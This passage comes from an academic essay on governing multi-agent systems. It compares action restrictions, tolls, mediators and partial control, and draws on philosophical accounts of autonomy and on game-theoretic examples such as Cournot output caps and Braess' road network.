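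The planner in this model can respond to hiding by adjusting the first-period bonus. If a higher bonus per unit makes agents lose more by hiding, as in the model's worked example, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as it would be with no second period. A governor that only forbids actions has no bonus to raise, but it can commit in advance to its later restrictions. If the platform promised a minimum of 12 for everybody on day 2, whatever it saw on day 1, a fast courier would have no reason to hide their speed and would deliver 10 + 12 = 22 parcels instead of 18.

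Agents can also mislead a learner more systematically. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy, a follower responds, and the leader learns the follower's payoffs from those responses. It shows that, in various versions of this game, the follower can always compute an optimal or near-optimal set of fake payoffs and behave as if they were its own. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes earlier work in which a leader who cares more about the future than the follower does can get truthful responses. The paper itself studies the reverse case, in which a patient follower exploits the leader.

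Having many agents may help the governor. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) finds that a principal who deals with many agents has a reason not to exploit those who have revealed what they can do, because the others would then stop revealing anything. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that agents respond only to the current terms, on the grounds that each is too small a part of the system to influence what the principal learns.

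That argument holds only if the governor learns one rule for everybody. If the platform set a common minimum from the average of 1,000 couriers, a single courier who held back would lose 0.8 and barely lower the minimum, although couriers who agreed to hold back together could still lower it. The counting method bases each agent's bans on that agent's own record, so every agent has a direct reason to manage what its record shows.

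## What a restriction costs an agent in autonomy

The minimum of 20 parcels reduces the fast courier's payoff from 5 to 0. That difference is one way to measure how much the rule harms the courier, but it leaves out the loss of control over how hard to work. Many people would resent that loss even if someone compensated them for the lost payoff.

### Three meanings of autonomy

Writers use "autonomy" to mean having many options, being able to reach one's own goals, or deciding for oneself. A restriction can affect these in opposite ways. Closing the link road in Braess' network leaves each driver with two routes instead of three, but every driver arrives 15 minutes earlier and still chooses a route. If a dispatcher kept the link open and assigned the routes, the average trip would be slightly shorter than with the link closed, but drivers would no longer choose their routes.

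Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes a graduate called Jill who becomes a teacher although she would have preferred civil engineering. Her society may have barred women from engineering, a local chieftain may have put pressure on her, or an official may have chosen for her. Foster adds that such interference can matter even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway. A governor that restricts actions interferes in the same way as Jill's society, by removing options. It doesn't change the agent's preferences, and it leaves the final choice to the agent unless only one action remains.

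The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that people lead autonomous lives only if they have the mental abilities to choose, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. He imagines a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody coerces the man, and he has many choices, such as when to eat and when to sleep, but his options are inadequate because none of them affects the course of his life.

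Raz's test of adequacy is whether people's options let them use all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving around, imagining things and forming attachments. In *Autonomy and Options*, the philosopher Steven Wall objects that this test is based on what people have in common, while the options a person needs also depend on the plans they have already made. Wall also rejects the maxim that more options are better, because some options tempt people away from their plans, and people sometimes need to close off options to commit themselves, as they do when they marry.

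Philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether a person or nature removed an option. Wall argues that this difference affects the value of a person's options less than most writers think. A driver would then lose about as much when an authority closes a road as when a landslide blocks it. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* reads Raz's account as deeply relational, which suggests that losing the road to someone else's decision is a different kind of loss.

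Raz also held that bad options add nothing to the value of autonomy. If that is right, forbidding harmful actions does not reduce the value of an agent's autonomy. Both Wall and *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* find the claim too strong. It would not help most governors even if it were true, because actions such as taking a link road or making 36 units of a product are not wrong in themselves and do harm only in combination with what others do.

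### The case for counting options

The degree of restriction treats autonomy as a matter of how many options an agent has. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, gave the best-known justification for doing so. They proposed three axioms for ranking sets of options by the freedom they offer:

- Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
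- A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

Together, these conditions leave only one possible ranking, in which the set with more options always offers more freedom, though each condition sounds harmless by itself. The proof starts with {a} and {b}, which tie because neither offers a choice. Adding c to both preserves the tie, so {a, c} ties with {b, c}. {c} and {d} also tie, so adding b to both shows that {b, c} ties with {b, d}. Therefore {a, c} ties with {b, d}, although they have no option in common. Repeating these steps shows that all sets of the same size tie. {a, b} offers more freedom than {a}, so adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} offers more than {a, c}, and so on for larger sets.

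Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting options a "naive principle". Its weak point is the axiom about adding a new option. A traveller who can only take a train and one who can only take a blue car have equal freedom. If both can now also take a red car, the axiom implies that they are still equally free. But the first traveller now has a real choice, while the second can choose little more than the colour of the car.

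In *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025) make the same objection by noting that ten ways of walking to work arguably offer less freedom than one way of walking and one of cycling. They also object that counting ignores how good the options are, since somebody who can walk to work gains nothing from permission to hop there on one leg.

The degree of restriction is a share, so it also ignores how many actions an agent has left. It is 0.5 both for an agent that loses one of two actions, and so has no choice left, and for an agent that loses 50 of 100. With continuous choices, the degree also depends on which quantity we measure. Suppose a van can cover 10 kilometres at any speed from 20 to 100 km/h, and the governor forbids speeds above 60 km/h. This rules out half of the range of speeds. If we instead describe the driver as choosing a travel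 time between 6 and 30 minutes, the same rule forbids times under 10 minutes, which is only a sixth of the range.

### Rankings that depend on what agents want

The main alternative in economics is to rank a set of options by its best option. An agent then loses nothing when the governor forbids an action it would not have chosen. When the governor forbids its favourite, it loses the difference in value between that action and the best one left. But under this ranking an agent allowed only its favourite action also loses nothing, so the ranking doesn't account for the value of deciding for oneself. Foster also describes compromises that count one set as freer than another only if it has more options and its best option is also better.

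Another approach starts from agents who don't yet know what they will want. Foster's effective freedom ranks one set at least as high as another if, for every preference the agent might turn out to have, its best option is at least as good. Suppose a commuter scores a bus at 7 in any weather, a bicycle at 9 on dry days and 2 on wet ones, and a car at 6 on dry days (when parking is hard to find) and 10 on wet ones. Three possible rules compare as follows:

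| Allowed | Number of options | Best score, dry day | Best score, wet day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bus lines | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Bicycle or car | 2 | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Car only | 1 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

Counting options ranks the rule that allows three bus lines first. Effective freedom instead ranks the rule that allows a bicycle and a car above the other two. It does not rank the buses against the car alone, because the buses are better on dry days and the car is better on wet ones. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed settling such cases by giving each possible preference a probability and averaging. If dry and wet days are equally likely, this method ranks the car above the buses.

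These rankings all require information that a governor of black-box agents lacks. Foster shows that if the agent could have any preference, effective freedom ranks one set above another only when it contains all the other's options and more. If every preference is also equally likely, Arrow's average can reduce to counting options, because a set's expected best option then depends only on its size. This is the best defence of the degree of restriction, which suits a governor that knows nothing about what agents want. But governors are rarely that ignorant. Even one that has never met the commuter can guess that anyone who dislikes one bus line will probably dislike the other two.

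### Counting what agents can bring about

An agent's actions matter to it mostly because of their results, which in a multi-agent system also depend on what others do. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) therefore measures freedom by an agent's menu, the set of outcomes it can bring about given what the others do. When the link road is open and everybody else uses it, a driver can choose between trips of 80 and 85 minutes. Closing the road leaves the driver two routes instead of three, but both take 65 minutes, which is faster than any route was before.

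Basteck and Lojkine study mechanisms in which agents report their preferences and honesty is always the best strategy. If agents' preferences can vary enough, one such mechanism is better for everybody than another if and only if it gives all agents more freedom. More freedom here means that agents' menus of outcomes never lose an outcome and sometimes gain one. So a change from one such mechanism to another that benefits everybody doesn't reduce anyone's freedom. The theorem doesn't cover drivers or competing firms, because they choose actions instead of reporting preferences, and their best action can depend on what others do.

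Empowerment is a measure of the same kind that needs no preferences at all. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed it in 2005 as a general measure of how much control an agent has. They took one of their ideas from the board game Othello, where players who keep more moves open tend to do better. But many moves can lead to the same result. A reader can turn a page with either hand, and someone who looks only at the page will see no difference. Klyubin and colleagues therefore measure how much an agent's actions can affect what it later perceives:

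empowerment = max I(A; S), over all choices of p(a)

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S is what its sensors register afterwards. The agent takes action a with probability p(a), its sensors then register s with probability p(s|a), and p(s) is the overall probability of s. The sum runs over all actions and readings. The mutual information, I(A; S), is the average number of bits that the reading reveals about the action. Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

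If the result of every action is certain, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. Take a robot that can stay put or move one square north, south, east or west. In the open, its five actions have five different results, so its empowerment over one step is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corridor with walls to the north and south, moving into a wall has the same result as staying put, so there are only three different results and its empowerment is 1.58 bits. Forbidding moves north and south gives a degree of restriction of 2/5 in both places, but it lowers the robot's empowerment by 0.74 bits in the open and not at all in the corridor.

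Rules can also increase empowerment. Suppose two agents share a lamp with two switches, and pressing either one toggles the lamp. If each agent presses its switch at random half the time, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever the other agent does, so both have an empowerment of 0 bits. If they must instead take turns, with only one allowed to use its switch each day, each agent has 1 bit of empowerment every other day, although the average degree of restriction has risen from 0 to 1/4. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports a related effect in simulations with continuous movement. An agent loses empowerment by interacting with others it can't predict, so agents that maximise their empowerment avoid collisions.

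The weakness of empowerment is that it takes no account of whether the agent cares about what it can change. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example with a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot controls which of the person's actions have any effect. It can follow either of two policies:

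- It activates seven switches that have nothing to do with any goal, and blocks the way to all four goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits.
- It turns off the switches and opens the way to the goals. The person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

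Empowerment is far higher under the policy that makes every goal unreachable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues contrast it with the probability that a person would reach each goal they might have if they tried. This probability is 0 for all four goals under the policy with the switches and 1 under the other. In the researchers' simulations of random environments without useless switches, rankings of situations by empowerment and by a score based on these probabilities still had a correlation of only 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A governor that wants to protect agents' ability to reach their goals therefore can't rely on empowerment. It needs a list of the goals they might have and a model of how they would pursue them.

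### A rule that every firm wants and wants to escape

When payoffs are known, we can measure a restriction's burden on one agent as the amount that agent would gain if the governor exempted it but kept the rule for everyone else.

In the Cournot market with a cap of 27, each firm earns 1,458. An exempted firm would respond to its rival's 27 units by making 54 − 27/2 = 40.5. The price would fall from 66 to 52.5, which is 40.5 above the unit cost, so the exempted firm would earn 40.5 × 40.5 = 1,640.25. The firm still under the cap would like to make more than 27 units but can't, and it would earn 27 × 40.5 = 1,093.5. The first number in each cell is firm 1's profit:

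| | Firm 2 obeys the cap | Firm 2 is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 obeys the cap** | 1,458, 1,458 | 1,093.5, 1,640.25 |
| **Firm 1 is exempt** | 1,640.25, 1,093.5 | 1,296, 1,296 |

The price of compliance is 1,640.25 − 1,458 = 182.25, which is more than the 162 that each firm gains from having the rule. A firm can therefore support the cap and still want to be exempt from it, so its complaints about its own limit are not evidence that the rule is bad. But a firm that alone has to obey has good reason to complain, because it earns less than the 1,296 it would get with no rule.

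The table is a prisoner's dilemma, since an exemption raises a firm's profit whatever the other firm does. If the governor sold exemptions for 150 each, a firm would gain 182.25 before the price if its rival had none and 202.5 if its rival had one, so both would buy. Each would end up with 1,296 − 150 = 1,146, which is less than the 1,296 it would have earned if the governor had never made a rule.

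The degree of restriction is also a poor guide to a rule's burden, as measured by the price of compliance. If the governor forbids only outputs between 27 and 55 instead of imposing the cap, the degree of restriction drops from 75% to 26%. But both rules forbid the 40.5 units that a firm wants to make when its rival makes 27, so the price of compliance is still 182.25.

### Reasons to leave agents free

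Apart from ethical reasons, Oesterle gives three practical reasons for keeping restrictions light. How strong these reasons are depends on whether the agents are people, programs acting for people, or programs written by the governor's own organisation.

One reason to leave agents some freedom is that a governor that doesn't know their payoffs cannot maximise social welfare by itself, so it needs them to act on their preferences. When a program books flights, the traveller's preferences are the ones that count, and the program's freedom is valuable because it lets those preferences affect the outcome. By contrast, a company that runs its own warehouse robots already knows their goals, because it set them.

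Any software agent, whoever owns it, may also have information the governor lacks, and agents together may find solutions that would take a central planner too long to calculate. A warehouse robot that can see a spilled pallet has more information about that aisle than the central computer does. But local knowledge is a reason to leave an agent free only if the agent will use it for something the governor also wants, as the diplomats did when they matched their neighbours' cards.

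Restrictions can also make a system less attractive to join. Suppose a firm could earn 1,200 in another market. It would stay if a cap applied to both the firm and its rival, but it would leave if the rival were exempt. The owner of a trading program usually decides whether to withdraw it from a market, so the governor has to consider whether owners will accept the rules. The governor has no such reason for restraint when the agents are robots that can't leave.

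The ethical reason to avoid restricting agents is that they may have a claim to decide for themselves, even when somebody else would decide better. Wall treats autonomy as a part of well-being, so on this view a program without well-being has no such claim. The people it acts for do, but their claim concerns their own options rather than the program's. Somebody saving for retirement loses a choice they would recognise if an exchange bars them from a whole class of investments, but not if it stops trading programs from cancelling orders within a millisecond. Counting the program's forbidden actions would not distinguish the two cases.

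Oesterle concludes that, other things being equal, less intervention is better, and suggests that a governor could choose the mildest of the restrictions that maximise its objective. This is a sensible tie-breaker, but it protects autonomy very little. A governor that followed it strictly would forbid 90% of all actions if doing so improved its objective by a hundredth of a percent. To prevent that, the objective has to include a penalty for restrictions, and somebody has to decide how large the penalty should be.

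### Equal rules with unequal burdens

A uniform restriction can burden some agents much more than others, even though it leaves them all the same actions. Oesterle considers such restrictions fair to all agents and calls this fairness an "extremely desirable property".

In a variant of the Cournot market, firm 1 still has a unit cost of 12, but firm 2 has older machines and a unit cost of 39. With no rule, firm 1 makes 45 units and firm 2 makes 18. A cap of 27 forces firm 1 to cut its output to 27. The price rises, and firm 2 expands to 27 units, which is what it would choose without a cap if firm 1 made 27.

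| | No cap | Cap of 27 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's profit | 2,025 | 1,458 | −567 |
| Firm 2's profit | 324 | 729 | +405 |
| Joint profit | 2,349 | 2,187 | −162 |

Both firms face the same rule, and their degree of restriction, calculated over outputs from 0 to 108, is 75%. But firm 1 would pay up to 567 for an exemption, while firm 2 would pay nothing. The cap raised both firms' profits when their costs were equal, but now it shifts profit from the efficient firm to the inefficient one and lowers total profit. A governor that knew only how many units each firm was allowed to make could not distinguish these two markets.

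Wall makes a similar point about people with his idea of vital options, which a person needs to continue the life they have chosen. Someone who has built a life around a family farm needs farming to remain possible, and other careers, however many, are no substitute. Wall doubts that any single set of options could be adequate for every member of a modern society. Similarly, a ban on vans in a city centre hardly affects a courier who already uses a bicycle, but it may end the business of one who delivers pianos.

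A governor can respond by giving agents different rules, such as a permit for the piano carrier. But it then has to find out who needs a permit, and every agent that would gain from one has a reason to exaggerate its need. The governor also gives up the protection against favouritism that uniform rules offer. Oesterle accepts that restrictions generally will not make every agent better off, and leaves fairness to be included in the governor's objective, since social welfare does not account for it.

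### Rules that agents can break in an emergency

A hard constraint also applies in situations its designer never imagined. A self-driving car that cannot cross a solid line has to wait behind a fallen tree until somebody clears the road, whereas a human driver would cross the line and, if necessary, justify it later. Always leaving agents the option of doing nothing does not solve the problem, because doing nothing is sometimes the most dangerous action, for instance on a railway crossing.

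Supporters of breakable rules can point out that the agent on the spot may have information the governor lacked when it made the rule. Harmless breaches also show the governor which rules are unnecessary, as they did for the traffic program IRON.

People who need guarantees can reply that much of a rule's value comes from what others no longer have to do. If all robots keep to the right, none of them has to watch for oncoming robots. Suppose instead that each robot may break the rule in an emergency, and wrongly believes it is in one on 1% of its trips. If 100 robots make one trip each, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is on the wrong side is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. All 100 then have to keep watching. Self-interest makes this worse, because a capped firm that can declare an emergency whenever it likes can earn 182.25 by doing so.

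Respect for autonomy doesn't always favour rules that agents can break, either. Wall counts the ability to make binding commitments among the things people need to live on their own terms. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would break a mere promise to stay once he heard the sirens. Two firms that would each like to promise to make only 27 units are in a similar position, since neither can trust the other unless something holds them both to their promises.

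Whether a hard constraint or a breakable rule does less harm depends on how often agents judge emergencies correctly. Suppose that in 10,000 trips, obeying the rule would be a mistake twice, causing 100 units of harm each time, and that agents allowed to break it would do so wrongly 30 times, causing 10 units each time. A hard constraint then causes 200 units of harm and a breakable rule 300, even if agents handle both real emergencies perfectly. If better sensors halved the number of wrongful breaches, the breakable rule would cause only 150. But averages like these offer little reassurance where a single breach could be catastrophic, as in a chemical plant.

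A governor can sometimes avoid the choice by writing an exception into the constraint, so that a car may cross the line when its cameras confirm that the lane is blocked. This keeps the guarantee, because other cars can predict when a car will be on the wrong side. It works only for emergencies that the designer foresaw and the system can verify. For other emergencies, a person on call could lift the ban, but a car stopped on a railway crossing may not have time to wait for permission.

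## Restrictions compared with prices, sanctions and voluntary schemes

A road authority that wants fewer cars on a road can close it or charge for it. It can also offer to choose routes for drivers who are willing to hand over the decision. If it owns some of the vehicles, it can send those another way and leave everybody else alone. Each method needs different information and a different kind of control:

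| Method | What the governor must know | What it must control |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Which actions lead to bad outcomes | The channel through which agents act |
| Reward shaping (tolls, fines, rewards) | How strongly agents respond to payments | Money, or something else that every agent values |
| Cooperative training | What good joint behaviour looks like | The agents' own policies |
| Mediation | The payoffs of the agents who delegate | The actions of those agents only |
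| Partial control | How the other agents will respond | A few agents of its own |

Oesterle objects that reward shaping relies on agents responding to the same payment in roughly the same way. The governor also needs enough money to keep paying agents, or enough power to keep fining them, until they change their behaviour. Finally, agents who anticipate the scheme can exploit it. This last objection also applies to restrictions, since couriers can hide their speed to get a lower minimum.

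Cooperative training means changing the agents so that they are able and inclined to cooperate without outside pressure. A company can do this with its own warehouse robots, but an exchange can't rewrite its customers' trading programs.

For agents that respond to money, a ban has the same effect as an infinite fine. Reward shaping seems more flexible because it can set any penalty between zero and infinity, but a ban also stops agents that are indifferent to money.

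### What a toll does on a congested road

In the earlier example of ten travellers, the bridge takes as many minutes as it has travellers, and the freeway always takes 10. Splitting the travellers evenly between the two would reduce their total time to 75 minutes, but closing a route cannot produce that split.

A toll can. A traveller who joins five others on the bridge slows each of them by a minute but ignores those five minutes when choosing a route. Marginal-cost pricing charges for them. If f travellers use a road and l(f) is the time it takes, the toll is

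f × l′(f)

where l′(f) is the delay that one more traveller adds for each person on the road. With five travellers on the bridge, the toll is 5 × 1, or the money equivalent of 5 minutes. The bridge then costs 5 + 5 = 10, the same as the freeway, so nobody gains by switching. As long as all drivers trade time for money at the same rate, such tolls always make the best assignment of routes an equilibrium.

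The travellers are no better off, however. Each still loses the equivalent of 10 minutes, which for those on the bridge is half time and half money. They gain only if the operator gives the money back. Sharing the 25 minutes' worth of tolls equally would leave each traveller better off by the equivalent of 2.5 minutes.

The refund matters even more in Braess' network with 4,000 drivers. The link road never gets slower, so its marginal-cost toll is zero, and the tolls fall on the two narrow roads instead. At the best assignment, each of these carries 2,250 drivers and costs them 22.5 minutes' worth of money. We can compare this with a closure and with a toll on the link alone:

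| | Average travel time (minutes) | Travel time plus toll |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 80 | 80 |
| Link closed | 65 | 65 |
| Marginal-cost tolls | 64.7 | 90 |
| Toll of 22.5 on the link only | 64.7 | 67.5 |

Marginal-cost tolls beat the closure by a third of a minute if the authority returns the money to drivers. If it keeps the money, drivers would prefer no intervention.

Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, proved that in networks with affine delays, when tolls count as a cost to drivers, marginal-cost tolls never improve on charging no tolls, and no other tolls beat the best set of road closures. Tolls can beat closures when roads can clog suddenly. For any even number n of junctions, they construct a network where the right tolls bring each driver's cost down to 1, while no set of closures gets it below n/2.

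### Drivers who value money differently

Suppose an employer pays the tolls of seven of the ten travellers. Those seven stay on the bridge whatever the toll, because the bridge takes 7 minutes with seven people on it and the freeway takes 10. Even if the other three take the freeway, the total is 49 + 30 = 79 minutes, and no toll can lower it to 75.

Tolls can still produce the best assignment of drivers to routes when drivers value money differently, provided every driver cares about money at least a little. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003) proved this in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* for any network in which all traffic has the same start and destination. The tolls need not be marginal-cost tolls, and their method for computing them requires knowing how drivers' attitudes to money vary. The drivers who mind paying most end up on the slower, cheaper routes.

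A governor without this knowledge can do harm. Brown and Marden (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Locally-Computed Incentives in Network Routing*, add a bypass that always takes 3 minutes to a version of Braess' network. Without tolls, all the drivers stay off the bypass and take 2 minutes each. With two units of traffic, the total is 4. Now the governor introduces marginal-cost tolls, but half the drivers ignore them:

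1. The drivers who ignore tolls all use the link, and take 2 minutes.
2. For the others, any route through the network now costs at least 2 minutes plus a toll worth 1. The bypass costs 3 minutes and no toll, so they have no reason to leave it.
3. The total travel time is 2 + 3 = 5, which is 25% worse than before.

The old traffic pattern is also an equilibrium under these tolls, so the tolls may cause harm but will not necessarily do so. Brown and Marden prove that if some drivers may ignore tolls, any rule that sets each road's toll from that road's own delay and traffic either changes nothing or makes some network worse. They also find a family of tolls that are safe on networks whose routes share no roads. On other networks, the authority needs to know the map, as it would to choose which road to close.

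The example also shows that training some agents to be more cooperative can leave the whole system worse off. A driver who pays a marginal-cost toll behaves like one who cares as much about other drivers' delay as their own. If a designer trained half of the cars to care in this way, those cars could also end up on the bypass, with the same total of 5.

### Closures and tolls in simulated traffic

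Oesterle, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *RAISE the Bar*, tested closures against tolls in a simulation that follows each car. At every junction, a car picks the next road on what is currently the best route to its destination. The time to cross a road with f cars on it is

l(f) = a + b × (f/c)ᵈ

where a is the time on an empty road, c is its capacity, and b and d determine how fast delays grow. The toll is d × (l(f) − l(0)), averaged with earlier tolls so that it doesn't jump. For this delay formula, that equals the marginal-cost toll.

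Each car has a "value of money" of 0, 1, 2 or 5, drawn at random. This is how many extra time steps the car will accept to avoid one unit of toll, so a car with a value of 0 ignores tolls. To measure equity, Oesterle and colleagues fitted a straight line to travel time against value of money. A slope of zero means that cars take equally long on average, whatever their value of money.

The study used road closures already known to help, rather than having the governor learn which roads to close. It therefore compares tolls with a good closure and leaves out the difficulty of finding one.

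The first test used a random network with 59 junctions, which they chose because closing one road improved traffic. Over ten runs, the closure and the tolls each cut average travel time by about 3%. The slope was 0.00 with the closure and 0.74 with tolls. At a slope of 0.74, a car with a value of 5 takes about 3.7 time steps longer than one with a value of 0, on trips that average around 17 steps. Both methods also shortened trips in two other random networks, with 50 and 34 junctions, where the slopes under tolls were 0.52 and 0.51.

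The second test extended the double Braess network to 21 pairs of origins and destinations. Each new pair turns a slow road from the previous network into a harmful shortcut, so the best set of closures differs from pair to pair. When all traffic travelled between one pair at a time, closures beat tolls by a few percentage points and kept the slope close to zero for every pair. Under tolls, the cars most sensitive to price had longer trips for some pairs, and the least sensitive cars had longer trips for others. Oesterle and colleagues note that the pattern depends on the network, but don't explain why it reverses.

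Tolling did much worse when the tolls were counted as part of the cost of travel. We would expect this from the theorem for affine delays, since all the roads in these networks have such delays. A city that spent the revenue on its residents would get a different result.

The comparison puts tolls at a disadvantage in other ways too. The toll formula is right for cars with a value of money of 1, but the average value was 2, so the tolls counted on average twice as much as they should have. A quarter of the cars ignored the tolls, so there was no guarantee that any tolls could produce the best assignment. Since every network had a closure that was known to help, the study can't show how closures would compare with tolls on an ordinary road network.

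The equity result is also less surprising than it looks, because without tolls a car's value of money doesn't affect its choice of route. The slope used to measure equity will therefore be close to zero for any closure, whatever its other effects. But closures can affect drivers differently depending on where they live, which the slope would not show. In the double Braess network, the two closures that shorten trips between one pair of places lengthen trips between the other pair from 17 time steps to 18.

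### Where tolls do better

Tolls work on roads that the authority wants to keep open but less crowded, such as the bridge. They also let drivers reveal how urgent their trips are. Suppose a minute is worth €3 to five urgent travellers and €1 to the other five. With a toll of €10, the bridge costs an urgent traveller 5 × 3 + 10 = €25 in time and toll, compared with €30 for the freeway, so all five stay on it. The others take the freeway, which costs them €10 in time. If the authority instead admitted five travellers to the bridge by lottery, total travel time would be the same 75 minutes, but the time lost would be worth €150 on average instead of €125.

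The traffic study treats this same pattern as a drawback of tolls, since the people who mind paying travel more slowly. Whether that is unfair depends on why they mind. A driver with no appointment loses little by taking the freeway, but one who is in as much of a hurry as the others and can't afford €10 loses a lot. The authority can't tell these two drivers apart from their choice of road.

A governor that doesn't want to charge can steer agents indirectly by making a resource scarce. Oesterle and colleagues outline a parking scheme in which closing some spaces in an area raises social welfare. Drivers may still go wherever they like, but having fewer available spaces makes driving to that area less attractive.

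### When the governor doesn't know the agents' costs

A price and a limit would work equally well if the governor knew exactly what compliance costs each agent. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) examines which leads to smaller losses when the governor doesn't know these costs exactly.

Suppose an exchange wants a trading program to send fewer messages because heavy traffic slows the system for everybody. If the trader has already cut q thousand messages, cutting another thousand costs either 6 more or 6 less than 10 + 2q, and only the trader knows which. The benefit to everyone else of cutting another thousand is 40 − q. The average cost equals the benefit at q = 10, where both are 30, so the exchange can either require a cut of 10 thousand messages or charge 30 per thousand.

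With the charge, the trader cuts messages until the next cut would cost more than 30. That gives a cut of 7 when costs are high and 13 when they are low. The ideal cuts would be 8 and 12. The charge makes the trader respond slightly too much, while the fixed limit of 10 doesn't allow any response. If the benefit instead falls steeply, as 70 − 4q, the ideal cuts are 9 and 11, and the limit comes closer:

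| | Ideal cuts | Loss with a limit of 10 | Loss with a charge of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit falls slowly (40 − q) | 8 or 12 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Benefit falls steeply (70 − 4q) | 9 or 11 | 3 | 12 |

Weitzman's general result, for costs and benefits that follow straight lines like these, is that the expected advantage of a price over a limit is

σ² × (C − B) / (2C²)

C is how steeply the cost of one more unit rises, B is how steeply its benefit falls, and σ² is the variance of the part of the cost that the governor doesn't know. A price is better than a limit when C is greater than B, and worse when C is smaller. Uncertainty about the benefit doesn't affect the choice unless it is correlated with the costs, because the agent responds only to its own costs.

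A limit is therefore the safer choice when a small overshoot does great damage, such as when a few more messages would crash the exchange. A price is safer when harm builds up gradually and agents' costs rise steeply. The result assumes that agents respond to the price and that the governor can set the limit at any level, which a governor that can only open or close a road can't do.

### Acting for agents who ask for it

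A mediator is a program that offers to act on behalf of agents. Agents can decline and act for themselves, so they keep all their original options.

One design, the Punishing Mediator, picks the best joint outcome if everybody delegates to it. If anybody refuses, it uses the agents who delegated to hurt those who didn't. On a restaurant booking site, for example, it would send all its users to the restaurant chosen by the one person who refused. This threat makes full delegation an equilibrium, but delegating is risky for anyone unsure that everybody else will.

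McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, propose a gentler rule:

1. Each agent submits an action and says whether it wants to delegate.
2. The mediator works out what each agent would get if everybody simply played the action they submitted.
3. It keeps the actions of agents who didn't delegate. For the others, it looks for replacement actions that leave none of the delegating agents worse off than in step 2.
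4. From these, it picks the combination with the highest total payoff for the delegating agents. If fewer than two agents delegate, it changes nothing.

In the table game, both agents can submit c and delegate. The submitted actions would earn them 1 each, so the mediator plays b for both and they earn 2 each. A ban on c has the same result, but the mediator doesn't need the power to block anything. Mediation does require the payoffs, or a good estimate of them, so it doesn't suit black-box agents.

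With two agents, delegating an action is never worse than playing it directly. McAleer and colleagues also state that any pure equilibrium in which both delegate has at least as high a total as any pure equilibrium of the original game. This is false, as the following game shows:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
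| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0, 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 11, 0 |

Both playing b is an equilibrium of the original game, with a total of 10. Suppose both submit a and delegate. No other outcome is at least as good for both, so agent 1 gets 6 and agent 2 gets 1. If agent 1 submits b or c instead, the mediator moves them both to b and agent 1 gets 5. If agent 2 submits b or c instead, the mediator picks the outcome with the highest total, both playing c, and agent 2 gets nothing. Neither gains by switching or by withdrawing from the mediator, so they can stay at a total of 7. The proof omits the case where the mediator, by maximising the total, leaves one agent with less than it would have at the good equilibrium.

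With more than two agents, one can sometimes earn more by staying out while the others delegate to a mediator. Suppose a third firm with the same costs joins the Cournot market. Without a mediator, each firm makes 27 units and earns 729. If all three delegate, the mediator can cut each to 18 units, and each earns 972. But if one firm stays out and keeps making 27, the mediator cuts the other two to 20.25 each, and the firm that stayed out earns 1,093.5. A cap of 18 units on every firm would remove the option of staying out.

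The Pareto Mediator nevertheless did well in simulations with learning agents. In random games, the Punishing Mediator did as well only when there were two agents with two actions each. It did worse as the games grew, and in games with many actions very few agents delegated to it. In Cleanup, a game in which two agents eat apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river, agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator every time. They never learned to delegate to the Punishing Mediator, because when one agent tried it, the other usually hadn't.

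In the restaurant experiment, McAleer and colleagues used review data to predict how much people would like 300 restaurants, each with 1 to 10 places. When the predictions were exactly right, the Pareto Mediator, to which agents delegate voluntarily, did nearly as well as a planner that assigned everyone a table. When people's tastes depended mostly on things the system couldn't see, the mediator did much better. Agents could stop delegating when it served them badly, whereas the planner kept sending people to restaurants they disliked.

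### Controlling a few agents and leaving the rest free

A designer who can't block, charge or represent other people's agents may still be able to add some of their own. In *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, Brafman and Tennenholtz consider a warehouse where a social law tells robots to return their tools. A new company then programs its robots to save time by ignoring the law. The designer responds by making some of their own robots punish offenders.

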